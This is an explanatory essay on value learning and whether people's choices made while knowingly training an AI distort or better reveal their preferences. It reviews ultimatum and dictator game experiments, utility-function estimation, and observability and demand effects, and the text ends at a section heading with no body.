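# Choices people make knowing they train an AI: distorted data or a better guide to their values?

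## How an AI infers values from choices, and why it matters whether people know

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems, called *value learners*, that work out what people want from what they choose, rate or say, and act on the result. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal down in advance, which is often the case. Nobody has a formula, for example, for a good route home or a fair waiting list. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a person's values as a function that gives a worth to every outcome the person cares about. The machine learns part of that function from the person's behaviour, forms its own version and tries to maximise it.

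The main family of methods is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes (in chess, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this rule and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, learned how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

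A route mostly affects the driver, but some AI systems learn values in order to divide something among several people. Those values include how much one person's gain should count against another's loss. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people for their preferences over the outcomes of policies for allocating donor hearts: deaths on the waiting list, results after surgery, geography and equity. They learned a utility function from the answers and used it to optimise the allocation policy. Leaving these trade-offs to a general-purpose chatbot is risky. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had language models allocate resources in a simulated society and found a strong default towards maximising total benefit, which often produced severe inequality.

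### Two games about dividing money

Economists study a simple version of the problem in the laboratory with two standard games, which *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) describes. In the *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and splits it between herself and a recipient, who makes no decision. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer makes one offer to split the sum, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing.

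If players cared only about their own money, dictators would give nothing, proposers would offer the smallest possible amount, and responders would accept it. Real players do otherwise, even when they are anonymous to each other and play only once. Dictators give away about 20 per cent on average. Many responders reject lopsided offers, giving up money to punish the proposer, and proposers, who often expect this, offer about 40 per cent. Fehr and Charness say that someone has *social preferences* when another person's material payoff affects her own utility, whether positively, so that she will pay to help him, or negatively, so that she will pay to hurt him.

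An offer in the ultimatum game is weak evidence of the proposer's generosity, because an even split may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that two language-model agents, one trained on a purely selfish utility function and the other on a moral one, both proposed equal splits. The selfish agent apparently did so because it expected the other side to demand a lot. In a dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) therefore used dictator games to study people who train an algorithm in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, since they did not have to model what each player believed about the other.

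### From a choice to a number

The inference begins with *revealed preference*, the idea that someone who takes X when she could have had Y prefers X. This assumes she knew what she was choosing. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. The assumption is fairly safe in a dictator game with the payoffs printed on the screen.

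Next comes a utility function, which turns "she cares about the other player" into something measurable. Klockmann and colleagues use this one:

U = (1 − αs − βr) × own payoff + (αs + βr) × other's payoff

The variable *s* is 1 when the chooser has less than the other player and 0 otherwise, and *r* is 1 when she has more and 0 otherwise. So β is the weight she gives to the other player's payoff when she is ahead, and α is the weight she gives it when she is behind. If both weights are zero, she is purely selfish. A positive β means she will give up money to help a player who has less than she does, and a negative α means she resents a player who has more.

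Suppose a dictator must choose between two options. X gives her 8 and the other person 2. Y gives each of them 6. Under X she is ahead, so its worth to her is (1 − β) × 8 + β × 2, or 8 − 6β. Under Y they are level, so its worth is 6. She prefers Y when 6 is greater than 8 − 6β, or when β is above one third. In that case, she is willing to give up 2 so that the other person gains 4.

The same function applies to the responder in an ultimatum game. If she accepts an offer of 2 out of 10, she gets 6 less than the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 + 6α to her, while rejecting is worth 0. If she rejects, her α must be below −1/3.

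People are not this consistent. Offered the same pair twice, a person may take X once and Y once. Klockmann and colleagues therefore add a noisy choice rule, the *logit* rule:

Probability of Y = exp(σU(Y)) / [exp(σU(X)) + exp(σU(Y))]

Here σ measures how strongly the chooser responds to differences in worth. She chooses at random when σ is 0 and almost always picks the better option when σ is large. With a β of 0.4, X is worth 5.6 and Y is worth 6, so she picks Y about 60 per cent of the time at σ = 1 and about 88 per cent at σ = 5.

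To estimate α, β and σ, the analyst looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A single pair of options isn't enough, however often the dictator faces it. If she picks Y in 18 of 30 rounds, her choices fit both a β of 0.40 with a σ of 1 and a β of 0.35 with a σ of 5. Klockmann and colleagues gave each dictator 30 different pairs, varying the cost of helping, the total payout and who received more. That variation lets an analyst distinguish weak concern for others from inconsistent choices. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 across five groups, all of whom knew that their choices would train an algorithm.

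Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same logic to sequences of actions, where the value of an action includes everything it leads to. Rawat and Rust show that econometricians and machine-learning researchers separately arrived at the same formula, which econometricians call logit and machine-learning researchers call softmax. Developers use a closely related formula to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that they collect judgements of which of two answers is better and fit a hidden reward to them by maximum likelihood, which can recover only differences in that reward. Even a complete record of behaviour fits many reward functions, so every such method depends on assumptions about how people choose.

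The method also works in messier settings than a list of payoffs. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, had 300 American adults play a cooking game in which the player with the easier kitchen could help the other cook by leaving onions on a bridge, which lowered her own score. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 among those who identified as White. Inverse reinforcement learning, applied to the players' moves, gave a higher estimated reward for leaving an onion on the bridge in the Latino group. Participants didn't have to answer questions about altruism, which the researchers consider an advantage over surveys of moral judgement.

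In the same game, players whom a computer-controlled partner had helped in the second round shared significantly more in the third. An AI trained on their third-round choices would have judged them more altruistic than one trained on their first-round choices. The estimate would have changed with the situation, which makes it hard to infer a fixed trait from behaviour.

### One person, two estimates

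*Training awareness*, a person's knowledge that a choice will be used to train an AI, is another such change in the situation. Suppose the dictator from the example picks X before she has heard of any training. This is her *baseline choice*. She then learns that an AI will study her decisions and use them to divide money, and she picks Y. This is a *training-aware choice*. If we read both choices strictly, the baseline choice puts her β below one third and the training-aware choice puts it above, so no single β fits both.

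Under the logit rule, a person with a β near one third would often switch by chance, and that may well explain a single pair of choices. It doesn't explain switches that mostly go one way across many choices or many people, because the noise in the model has no systematic direction and does not depend on what the chooser has been told. Experimenters have found shifts of this kind in some settings and none in others.

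*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related gap in the standard model. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act roughly optimally, but someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are systematically misleading. The paper deals with this by modeling how she learns. This works because everyone agrees that her true preference is what she likes, and that her choices approach it over time. There is no such agreement about where the true preference lies when people know their choices train an AI.

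Averaging the two choices does not resolve the conflict between them. If the model weights one choice of X and one choice of Y equally, its best estimate of β is exactly one third, the value at which the two options are worth the same. The learner would then act as if the woman did not care which option she got, even though she made a choice both times.

Suppose the AI must choose on her behalf between two options: 10 for her and nothing for the other person, or 7 for her and 5 for the other. By her own values, the second option is better if β is above 0.375. An AI that estimates β at 0.2 from her baseline choice will leave the other person with nothing, while one that estimates it at 0.45 from her training-aware choice will give him 5. Copying her choices without a utility function doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which choices the AI should copy. The algorithm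 in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment never estimated β. It predicted each dictator's 31st choice from patterns in the first 30, and the players were paid according to that prediction.

Knowing that her choices train an AI can also change the estimate of a person's values without changing the values themselves. In one of Klockmann and colleagues' treatments, the dictator had an even chance of receiving the payoff that the algorithm's decision assigned to the recipient. By their calculation, a dictator interested only in her own expected earnings would then choose as though she gave the recipient's payoff a weight of 0.25, which would make her look mildly generous when she was not. Anyone interpreting a shift in choices as a change in values therefore first needs to know what the chooser stood to gain from the trained system.

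How much this matters depends on the AI's job. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish between a proxy agent, which should replicate its user's attitudes to risk, and an off-the-shelf tool, whose developers set or tightly constrain those attitudes. The same distinction applies to generosity. A tool's developers can pick a β and defend it in public, but a proxy has to take its β from the user, who has supplied two different values here.

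### What could make the aware choice better

The argument that training-aware choices are the better guide to people's values, because people knew what was at stake, combines three claims that need different evidence.

One is that the aware choice has a wider *scope*, meaning that it covers more cases. A dictator who knows that an AI will go on dividing money may stop asking what she wants from this 12 and ask how such sums should be split in general. She is then making a *policy-level choice*, a rule for many future cases. There is a good reason to prefer such a choice, since a value learner always has to act in situations its users never demonstrated, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. But she can want the 8 today and favour equal shares as a standing rule without contradicting herself. If the AI will only ever handle cases like today's, the wider scope of her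 second answer is no reason to prefer it.

Another claim is that the aware choice involved more *reflection*, so it comes closer to her *considered preference*, the one she would hold and stand by after thinking it over with adequate information. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless. If not, some preferences deserve more weight than others, and those that survive reflection are the obvious candidates. But knowing that her choice will train an AI may not make a person reflect, since she can understand that it will govern a thousand cases and still make it in two seconds.

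The last claim is that the choice is *sincere*, meaning that she picks Y because she wants the other person to have 6, not because she wants to look generous to an audience, even a mechanical one. Choosing in order to look good, to others or to oneself, is *self-presentation*, and Fehr and Charness treat self-image and social image as motives for generosity in their own right. The utility function describes how a person ranks options but not her reasons, so a β of 0.45 fits both a dictator who cares about the recipient and one who wants to appear to care. Thinking longer doesn't guarantee sincerity, since people can deliberate at length about how to appear generous.

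There are three main ways for the learner to decide which estimate to act on. It can treat the baseline choice as the evidence, and estimate and remove the bias that awareness introduces. It can prefer the changed choice, on the ground that a person who knows how her choice will be used gives a better account of what she wants the AI to do. Or it can treat the choice as teaching and infer what she was trying to convey, given that she knew a machine was learning from her. That may be a β that neither choice shows when taken at face value.

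## What people do when told their choices train an AI

All three ways of reading a training-aware choice assume that people choose differently once they know about the training. The most direct evidence for this comes from a series of ultimatum-game experiments at Washington University in St. Louis, in which some players knew that an AI would learn from them and others did not. Klockmann and colleagues used dictator games to test a narrower question, whether people who already know they are training an algorithm become more generous when it will affect strangers too. The St. Louis players changed their behaviour readily, at very little cost to themselves, while the dictators showed a clear change only when they might personally end up with a recipient's share.

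### Turning down money to teach a machine

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), every participant was a responder, who accepted or rejected each of 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. The responder's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

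In the first experiment, all participants knew there would be a follow-up session within a few weeks, and they were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 110 people learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in the follow-up. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 people heard nothing about training and saw no webcam.

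People told that their choices would train an AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the controls (t = 2.62, p = 0.01). If the information had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time. For groups of this size, the result corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations in people's acceptance rates, which is noticeable but not large. The two groups accepted fair offers at similar rates (p = 0.58), so the information made people less willing to accept unfair offers in particular, rather than offers in general.

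Players may have been acting out of self-interest, though. Their bonus was 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and it was due to rise to 15 per cent in the follow-up. A responder who taught the AI that she would reject $2 might hope to be offered $5 in the follow-up, when each dollar would add three times as much to her bonus.

The second experiment added a group of 107 people who trained an AI knowing that other participants would face it but they never would. Another 127 people trained an AI that they expected to face themselves, and 101 served as controls. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the controls did (t = 4.67 for those training for themselves and 4.99 for those training for others, p < 0.001 for both). The differences were roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, larger than in the first experiment, although chance could account for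 the increase.

The two training groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.69). With samples of this size, the true difference could still be as large as about 0.3 standard deviations, so self-interest may have played some part, but it can't have been the main reason. A subtler kind of self-interest is harder to rule out. Someone training an AI for strangers could have hoped that strangers were doing the same for her. Treiman and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it with people who play only once and so cannot benefit from anyone else's training.

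In the second experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer of the "fair" offers, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4, which is about what human proposers offer on average. Some participants therefore seem to have taught the AI a stricter standard than people usually apply to each other. The first experiment showed no such difference at $4, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

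The participants had very little money at stake. Rejecting an offer of $3 lost a player 15 cents, and only if the draw happened to pick that round. If every amount came up equally often, a person who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up an average of 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake, because responders in other ultimatum games accept more unfair offers as the sums grow. The low stakes matter less when applying the result to everyday software, where people also lose nothing by skipping a video to influence a recommender, but they matter a great deal for a value learner that studies high-stakes decisions.

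The researchers also did not tell participants how the AI would learn. It might have learned to maximise its own earnings, minimise the participant's earnings or make fair offers, and a rejection would have affected its learning differently in each case. Participants had to guess, and their behaviour fits the obvious guess that an AI whose low offers keep being rejected will start to make higher ones. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt if they know the AI's goal, and perhaps to become more punitive towards an AI that aims to maximise its own rewards. So the size of the shift partly reflects how people imagine machine learning works, and it might change if a developer explained the algorithm properly.

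People don't always teach an AI to be fair, either. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay as an early sign that people change their behaviour to suit their own motives when they can train an AI.

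### A change that lasted after the training ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their play to teach an AI proposer to be fair, whether or not they could benefit directly. The repeated result makes a fluke unlikely, but all five experiments came from one team using one game, and some may overlap with the two from 2023. They are therefore weaker evidence than five replications from independent laboratories would be.

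The webcam icon beside every offer could have made participants feel watched, and people who feel watched tend to behave better. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that in one experiment the researchers removed the icon, and participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer. A sense of being observed may still have contributed, because people who know that an AI will learn from their choices also know that those choices are being recorded.

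Participants played again two or three days after the first session, which had taken only about five minutes. This time the researchers told them that their responses would not train an AI. The most surprising result was that those who had trained one in the first session kept playing as they had before.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual, because participants kept it up after the reason for it, training an AI, had gone. But teaching an AI was not the only reason to reject an unfair offer. Responders reject unfair offers to punish the proposer even when no AI is being trained, and that reason still applied in the second session. A participant might also have wanted to be consistent with what she did earlier in the week. Or she might have worked out in the first session which offers nobody should have to accept, and then stuck to her conclusion.

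A value learner would have to treat these cases differently. If people were acting out of habit in the second session, their choices there are poor evidence of what they want, and the distortion from training has spread into data that look clean. If they had changed their minds about what is fair, their training-aware choices were the better guide to their considered preferences, and the second session is further evidence of those preferences. Five minutes is a short time to form a habit or to revise one's view of fairness.

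The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, training the AI mainly gave people an excuse to refuse. Players in the control group would also have liked to refuse the $2 but had less of an excuse, so their choice to accept it would be the one that needs explaining.

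Whatever its cause, this persistence makes it harder to measure the effect of awareness and subtract it. The natural method is to compare the same person's choices with and without a training notice. If that person trains the AI first, their later "baseline" choices will include some of the change, and the comparison will understate it. Researchers therefore need to record the baseline first, from people who have not recently trained anything similar. How long ago that training must have been is unknown, because the second session took place within days of the first.

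### Most people do not read the notice

People using a real service usually learn from a consent form that their choices may train an AI. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) examined how such forms affect behaviour in two further ultimatum-game experiments. The first varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

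In the second experiment, the researchers compared brief disclosures with detailed ones. Reading times and changes in behaviour were similar for both, so the extra detail did not make people engage more.

People who tick a consent box count legally as aware of the training, but they may choose as they would have without the box. In data from a service with a consent form, most people's choices are therefore probably close to what they would have been otherwise, while a minority's have shifted. Applying the same correction to everyone who consented would distort the majority's data. The developer would need to know who read the notice, which a consent record does not show, though a log of reading times might.

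The comparison between readers and non-readers should be treated with caution because reading was voluntary, and people who read a notice about AI training may also be people who reject unfair offers anyway. Comparing everyone who had the chance to read with everyone who had no chance to would avoid this problem, because assignment to those groups would be random. The earlier experiments come close to that. Participants in randomly assigned training groups got the information without having to ask for it, and behaviour changed. So the information itself affects some people, even if part of the gap between readers and non-readers comes from who chooses to read. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) investigated in a separate set of experiments whether the change is intuitive or deliberate.

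Outside the laboratory, people can also withhold their data. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied contributors to Unsplash, a photo-sharing site, whose pictures became training data for commercial AI. They note that creators can limit access to existing work, change what they make next, or stop making anything. A responder in an ultimatum game has to answer all 24 offers, so the experiments can detect people who change their answers but not people who would rather give none.

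### Dictators who all knew about the algorithm

Klockmann and colleagues recruited 322 students in Frankfurt in the summer of 2020 and ran the sessions over video calls. They divided the students into 161 pairs, each with one dictator and one recipient. Both first earned 1,200 points by searching for number sequences in grids of zeros and ones, so the recipient had worked as hard for the money as the dictator. The dictator then made her 30 choices between two options, X and Y. X never paid her less than Y, and the researchers call it the selfish option.

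The algorithm that made the 31st choice was a random forest, a standard classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The pair was paid for the algorithm's decision and for one of the 30 earlier rounds, picked at random. That one decision therefore counted for as much of their income as all 30 of the dictator's decisions combined, which gave her a strong reason to care about what the algorithm learned.

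Every dictator knew before her first choice that her choices would train an AI, even in the condition named "Baseline". The study's five conditions vary whom the AI will affect and whether the dictator could suffer from its decisions. Because every dictator knew about the training, the study cannot show whether awareness itself changes what dictators do.

In the Baseline condition, the algorithm affected only the present pair. In the Externality condition, the dictator's choices also helped train an algorithm that would decide for a future pair of strangers, with no effect on her own pay. In the Offspring condition, she would later receive half of what the algorithm gave the future dictator, and her partner would receive half of what it gave the future recipient. In the Offspring Switch condition, there was an even chance that these later payments would be swapped, leaving her with half of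 the future recipient's payoff.

The fifth condition, Switch, controlled for the effect of swapping alone. The dictator and her partner had a 50% chance of swapping payoffs from the 31st decision, and there was no future pair.

| Condition | Dictators | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted | α | β | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 11.4 |
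| Externality | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 0.07 | 0.34 | 11.9 |
| Offspring | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% | −0.04 | 0.34 | 9.9 |
| Offspring Switch | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% | 0.25 | 0.51 | 13.9 |
| Switch | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% | 0.12 | 0.49 | 12.3 |

Interests conflicted when X paid the dictator more and Y paid the recipient more. As before, α is the weight the dictator puts on the recipient's payoff when she earns less than the recipient, and β is the weight when she earns more.

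Knowing that the results would affect strangers made no visible difference. Selfish choices went from 70.3 per cent in Baseline to 71.1 per cent in Externality (p = 0.85). This null result is weaker than it looks, because each group had only 34 dictators. The standard errors allow for anything from a fall in selfish choices of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 9, and the researchers had planned the study to detect an effect of about 7. The data therefore rule out a large increase in generosity towards the future pair, but not a modest one.

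Linking the dictator's pay to the future pair did not significantly change her choices either. When she might later receive the recipient's payment, however, the share of selfish choices fell from 73.0 per cent in the Offspring treatment to 58.7 per cent in Offspring Switch (p < 0.001). Where interests conflicted, the share fell from 73.0 to 48.4 per cent.

Some of this is ordinary self-interest. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that a dictator who cared only about her expected earnings would act in Offspring Switch as if she gave the recipient's payoff a weight of 0.1. Compared with Offspring, the estimate of α rose by 0.29 and that of β by 0.16, so expected earnings explain only part of the change. A dislike of risk, which is not included in the calculation, might explain some of the rest, because someone who does not know which of two shares she will get can protect herself by making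 them more equal.

The Switch condition helps test whether dictators were only protecting their income, because its swap puts more of their money at risk. If they were, they should have been less selfish in Switch than in Offspring Switch. The researchers calculated that a person maximising expected earnings would choose X in 70 per cent of rounds in Switch and 80 per cent in Offspring Switch. The real dictators instead chose X more often in Switch (63.9 per cent) than in Offspring Switch (58.7 per cent).

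Klockmann and colleagues suggest that when dictators' choices affected an independent future pair, this led them to think as if behind a "veil of ignorance". In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. On this view, people take responsibility for what they teach an algorithm only when its decisions could affect them too.

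This interpretation depends on the difference between Offspring Switch and Switch, for which the evidence is weak. The difference was not significant across all choices (p = 0.081), only for choices with conflicting interests (p = 0.039) and for α (p = 0.030). When researchers make many comparisons, a few will fall below 0.05 by chance, so statistical corrections set a stricter threshold. After correction, those two differences held only at the 10 per cent level, and only under the most lenient of the three methods used. The difference between Offspring Switch and Offspring held at the 5 per cent level on all four measures (both shares of selfish choices, α and β). The fall from Baseline to Switch was not significant even before correction (p = 0.087).

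There is good evidence that dictators who train an algorithm for a future pair become less selfish when they might receive a recipient's share of the later payments. There is much weaker evidence that concern for the future pair makes them less selfish.

Whether dictators were generous depended on how the selfish option affected the total payout. When it reduced the total, they took it 27 per cent of the time in Offspring Switch and 38 per cent in Switch. When it increased the total, they took it more than 90 per cent of the time in both conditions. An algorithm that learned only to be generous from these choices would therefore have misrepresented the dictators' preferences.

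Decision times followed a similar pattern. Dictators took 41 per cent longer per choice in Offspring Switch than in Offspring, or closer to 60 per cent longer if we exclude the three seconds that the software made everyone wait. They were also faster in Offspring than in Externality (p = 0.001), although their choices hardly differed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the extra time need not mean moral reflection, because a rule under which payments may swap is harder to think through.

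### What a choice teaches in each game

The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the St. Louis researchers compared people who knew about the training with people who did not, while in Frankfurt everyone knew. Even if a dictator-game study included an uninformed group, its results might differ from those of the ultimatum games, because players in the two games teach the AI in different ways.

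A responder who rejects $2 wants the AI to learn that low offers fail and to make better ones. In the dictator game, the algorithm instead treats the dictator's choices as examples of how to divide money and copies them. The dictator can make it generous only by being generous herself, and if she wants it to pay her well in round 31, she should give it selfish examples. When a player will meet the AI she trains, self-interest therefore pushes her towards rejecting unfair offers in the ultimatum game and towards selfishness in the dictator game.

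This also affects what a value learner would conclude if it took a rejection at face value. In the utility function that Klockmann and colleagues use, a responder who turns down $3 out of $10 must have an α below −0.75. One who turns down $4 must have an α below −2, which means she would pay $2 to take $3 away from someone better off than she is. Few people are that spiteful. The extra rejections by people who were training an AI make more sense as an attempt to raise its future offers, but the function has no term for that motive. A learner that ignored it would conclude that people who want fairer machines are unusually envious.

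The beneficiaries differ as well. Someone who trains an AI proposer to make better offers helps the people who will face it, and the only loser is a machine that has no use for money. Someone who trains an algorithm to be generous on behalf of a future dictator takes money from one stranger and gives it to another. It is not obvious that she ought to do this, or that a fair-minded person would want to. Her influence in the Externality condition was diluted too, since the algorithm gave the future dictator's own 30 choices the same weight as hers. (In a companion study, the same researchers had many people train one algorithm.)

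Generosity also cost the dictators more than it cost the responders. The dictators received the full payoff from the round that counted, at one euro per 100 points, and participants earned about 13 euros on average. The responders played for 5 per cent of the sums shown on the screen.

Treiman and colleagues list the dictator game among the settings where their finding still needs testing. The missing experiment would give one group of dictators the Frankfurt instructions and another the same 30 choices with no mention of an algorithm, and pay both the same way. If the responders in St. Louis had a general wish to make AI fair, the informed dictators should give away more than the uninformed ones. If the responders were using rejection to bargain, an option dictators don't have, the two groups should give away about the same amount.

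## The view that knowing about training distorts the data

It is natural to read the extra rejections in the St. Louis results as measurement error. The AI was meant to learn how people trade money against fairness, and telling participants about the training changed their choices. Treiman and colleagues lean towards this reading. They argue that developers often train AI on human behaviour and assume that the behaviour is unbiased. This assumption is false because people who know about the training change what they do in order to shape the AI, so their behaviour during training need not match their baseline preferences. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this is a problem for algorithms that aim to learn "unbiased representations of human preferences".

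This conclusion applies only to a developer who wants baseline preferences. Training-aware choices are the wrong data for her, but that doesn't show she should want baseline preferences. The same researchers also write that their participants "preferred to train AI to be fair", so the shift expresses a preference too. Calling it a distortion requires the further premise that the preference worth learning is the one people act on when they are not teaching anybody.

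There is a good case for that premise. If a woman's AI settles shared bills, leaves tips and answers charity appeals for her, and she gives more while training it than she ever does otherwise, an assistant that copies those choices will give away more of her money than she normally would. She will see this on her bank statement and may well switch the assistant off. An assistant that copies her baseline choices at least repeats a pattern she has lived with for years. Ho, one of the St. Louis researchers, told WashU that many recent failures of AI come from a mismatch between the conditions of training and use.

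People's choices may also vary with the wording of the notice that tells them they are training an AI. If two wordings lead to different estimates of the same person's generosity, it is hard to say which estimate is accurate.

### How an audience inflates an estimate of generosity

The best-developed account of such a bias comes from economics. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled a person deciding how much to contribute to a good cause. She considers what contributing is worth to her in itself, what it costs or pays her, and what observers will conclude about her. The last consideration gives her an image payoff:

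Image payoff = x × (a × how altruistic observers think she is − b × how greedy they think she is)

The weights a and b measure how much she cares about each opinion. The factor x measures how visible her action is: how likely others are to see it, how many will hear of it, and how long the record will last. A training notice could plausibly raise all of these if she thinks of the machine or its developers as an audience.

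Adding a simplified image payoff to the utility function from the dictator game gives, for a dictator who has at least as much as the recipient:

U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff + x × G

G is what the generous option would earn her in reputation if it were fully visible. For the selfish option it is zero.

Suppose her true β is 0.2 and G is 2. She has 12 and the other person has nothing, but she can pay for him to receive 6. When nobody is watching, x is 0 and she pays only if the price is below 1.5. At exactly 1.5, the loss to her (0.8 × 1.5) equals the value she places on his gain (0.2 × 6). When x is 1, her reputation adds 2 to the benefit, and she will pay anything up to 4. A learner without an image term attributes that willingness to pay entirely to β and infers a value of 0.4, twice the true figure.

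| Visibility (x) | Highest price she will pay | β estimated without an image term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

Suppose this learner then chooses for her between two options: 10 for her and nothing for the other person, or 7 for her and 5 for him. With its estimate of 0.4, it picks the second. By her own β of 0.2, that option is worth 6.6 to her, while keeping the 10 is worth 8. If the AI acts in private, she also doesn't get the reputation that made her generous.

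*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes using utility functions to generate examples for fine-tuning language models, so that a model learns a systematic link between payoffs and actions. If developers generated those examples using an inflated β from an experiment, every example would reflect the inflated value.

In the model, the bias also shrinks as the stakes grow, if the reputational gain stays the same. Multiplying all the sums of money in the example by ten lowers the estimate at full visibility from 0.40 to 0.23. Image should therefore matter most in low-stakes experiments, such as the St. Louis one, where responders were playing for cents. The assumption of a fixed gain is rough, though, because reputation in Bénabou and Tirole's model depends on what observers infer, and a larger sacrifice may impress them more.

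Subtracting a constant won't always correct the distortion, because visibility can also remove information. At a price of 1.5 and full visibility, even a dictator with a β of zero pays, since the reputation is worth more than the price. Everybody then acts generously, so the learner's data can't distinguish selfish people from kind ones. *Moral Inversion* (2026) analyses a related problem in groups. When people gain something by endorsing a view, and everyone knows they do, the next person learns something different from their endorsements, although nobody's private information has changed.

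### How large the effects are

The largest body of evidence concerns whether people act more generously when others can see them. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 effects from 117 papers with 788,164 participants. They found a correlation of 0.14 between being observable and acting generously (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.11 to 0.18). For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a small difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

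The correlation varies widely around the average. It was 0.12 in bargaining games, which include the dictator game, and 0.08 outside the laboratory. It was 0.35 when someone was present only to watch, as in one experiment where observers stood directly behind the participants. The spread of results implies that being seen would make people slightly less generous in roughly a fifth of settings. *Green when seen?*, a registered report on environmental conservation, found no support for an effect of observability in the laboratory. A developer therefore can't correct her own data by subtracting the average effect found in the literature.

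Participants might also infer from a training notice what the researchers hope to see, and change their choices to match. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect, and de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found a way to put bounds on its size by pushing participants in both directions. In a dictator game, for example, they told some people that they expected them to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less. If these open statements influence people more than any accidental hint in an ordinary experiment, the choice people would make without a demand effect lies between the two results.

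de Quidt and colleagues tried this on about 19,000 people across eleven standard tasks. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and it was between 0.2 and 0.3 for dictators and for responders in the ultimatum game. They also tried a blunter instruction, telling people "You will do us a favor" by choosing more, or less, than they normally would. The average gap rose to 0.6. Dictators whom the researchers asked to give less gave 42 per cent less than those whom they asked to give more, compared with 17 per cent for the milder statement.

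| Evidence | What differed between groups | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues, first experiment | Notice of AI training | 0.36 |
| Treiman and colleagues, second experiment | Notice of AI training | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Bradley and colleagues, all studies | Observability | 0.28 |
| Bradley and colleagues, bargaining games | Observability | 0.24 |
| Bradley and colleagues, outside the laboratory | Observability | 0.15 |
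| de Quidt and colleagues, all tasks | Stated expectation, high or low | 0.13 |
| de Quidt and colleagues, dictators and ultimatum responders | Stated expectation, high or low | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| de Quidt and colleagues, all tasks | Request for a favour, high or low | 0.6 |

On these figures, observation or demand could account for most of the shift in the first St. Louis experiment, but for less than half of the shift in the second. The comparison is loose, because each St. Louis figure could be off by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction, and because rejecting an unfair offer is not quite generosity, since it leaves the proposer with nothing. One also can't simply add the two effects together, because people may behave better under observation partly to please the observer.

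It also matters which of de Quidt and colleagues' instructions a training notice resembles. The notice in St. Louis never told participants which way to choose, so it seems closer to the milder instruction. But it appeared in every round, beside a picture of a webcam, and a participant who guessed that the researchers hoped for a fair AI might have taken it as a request to choose fairly.

### Whether image explains the extra rejections

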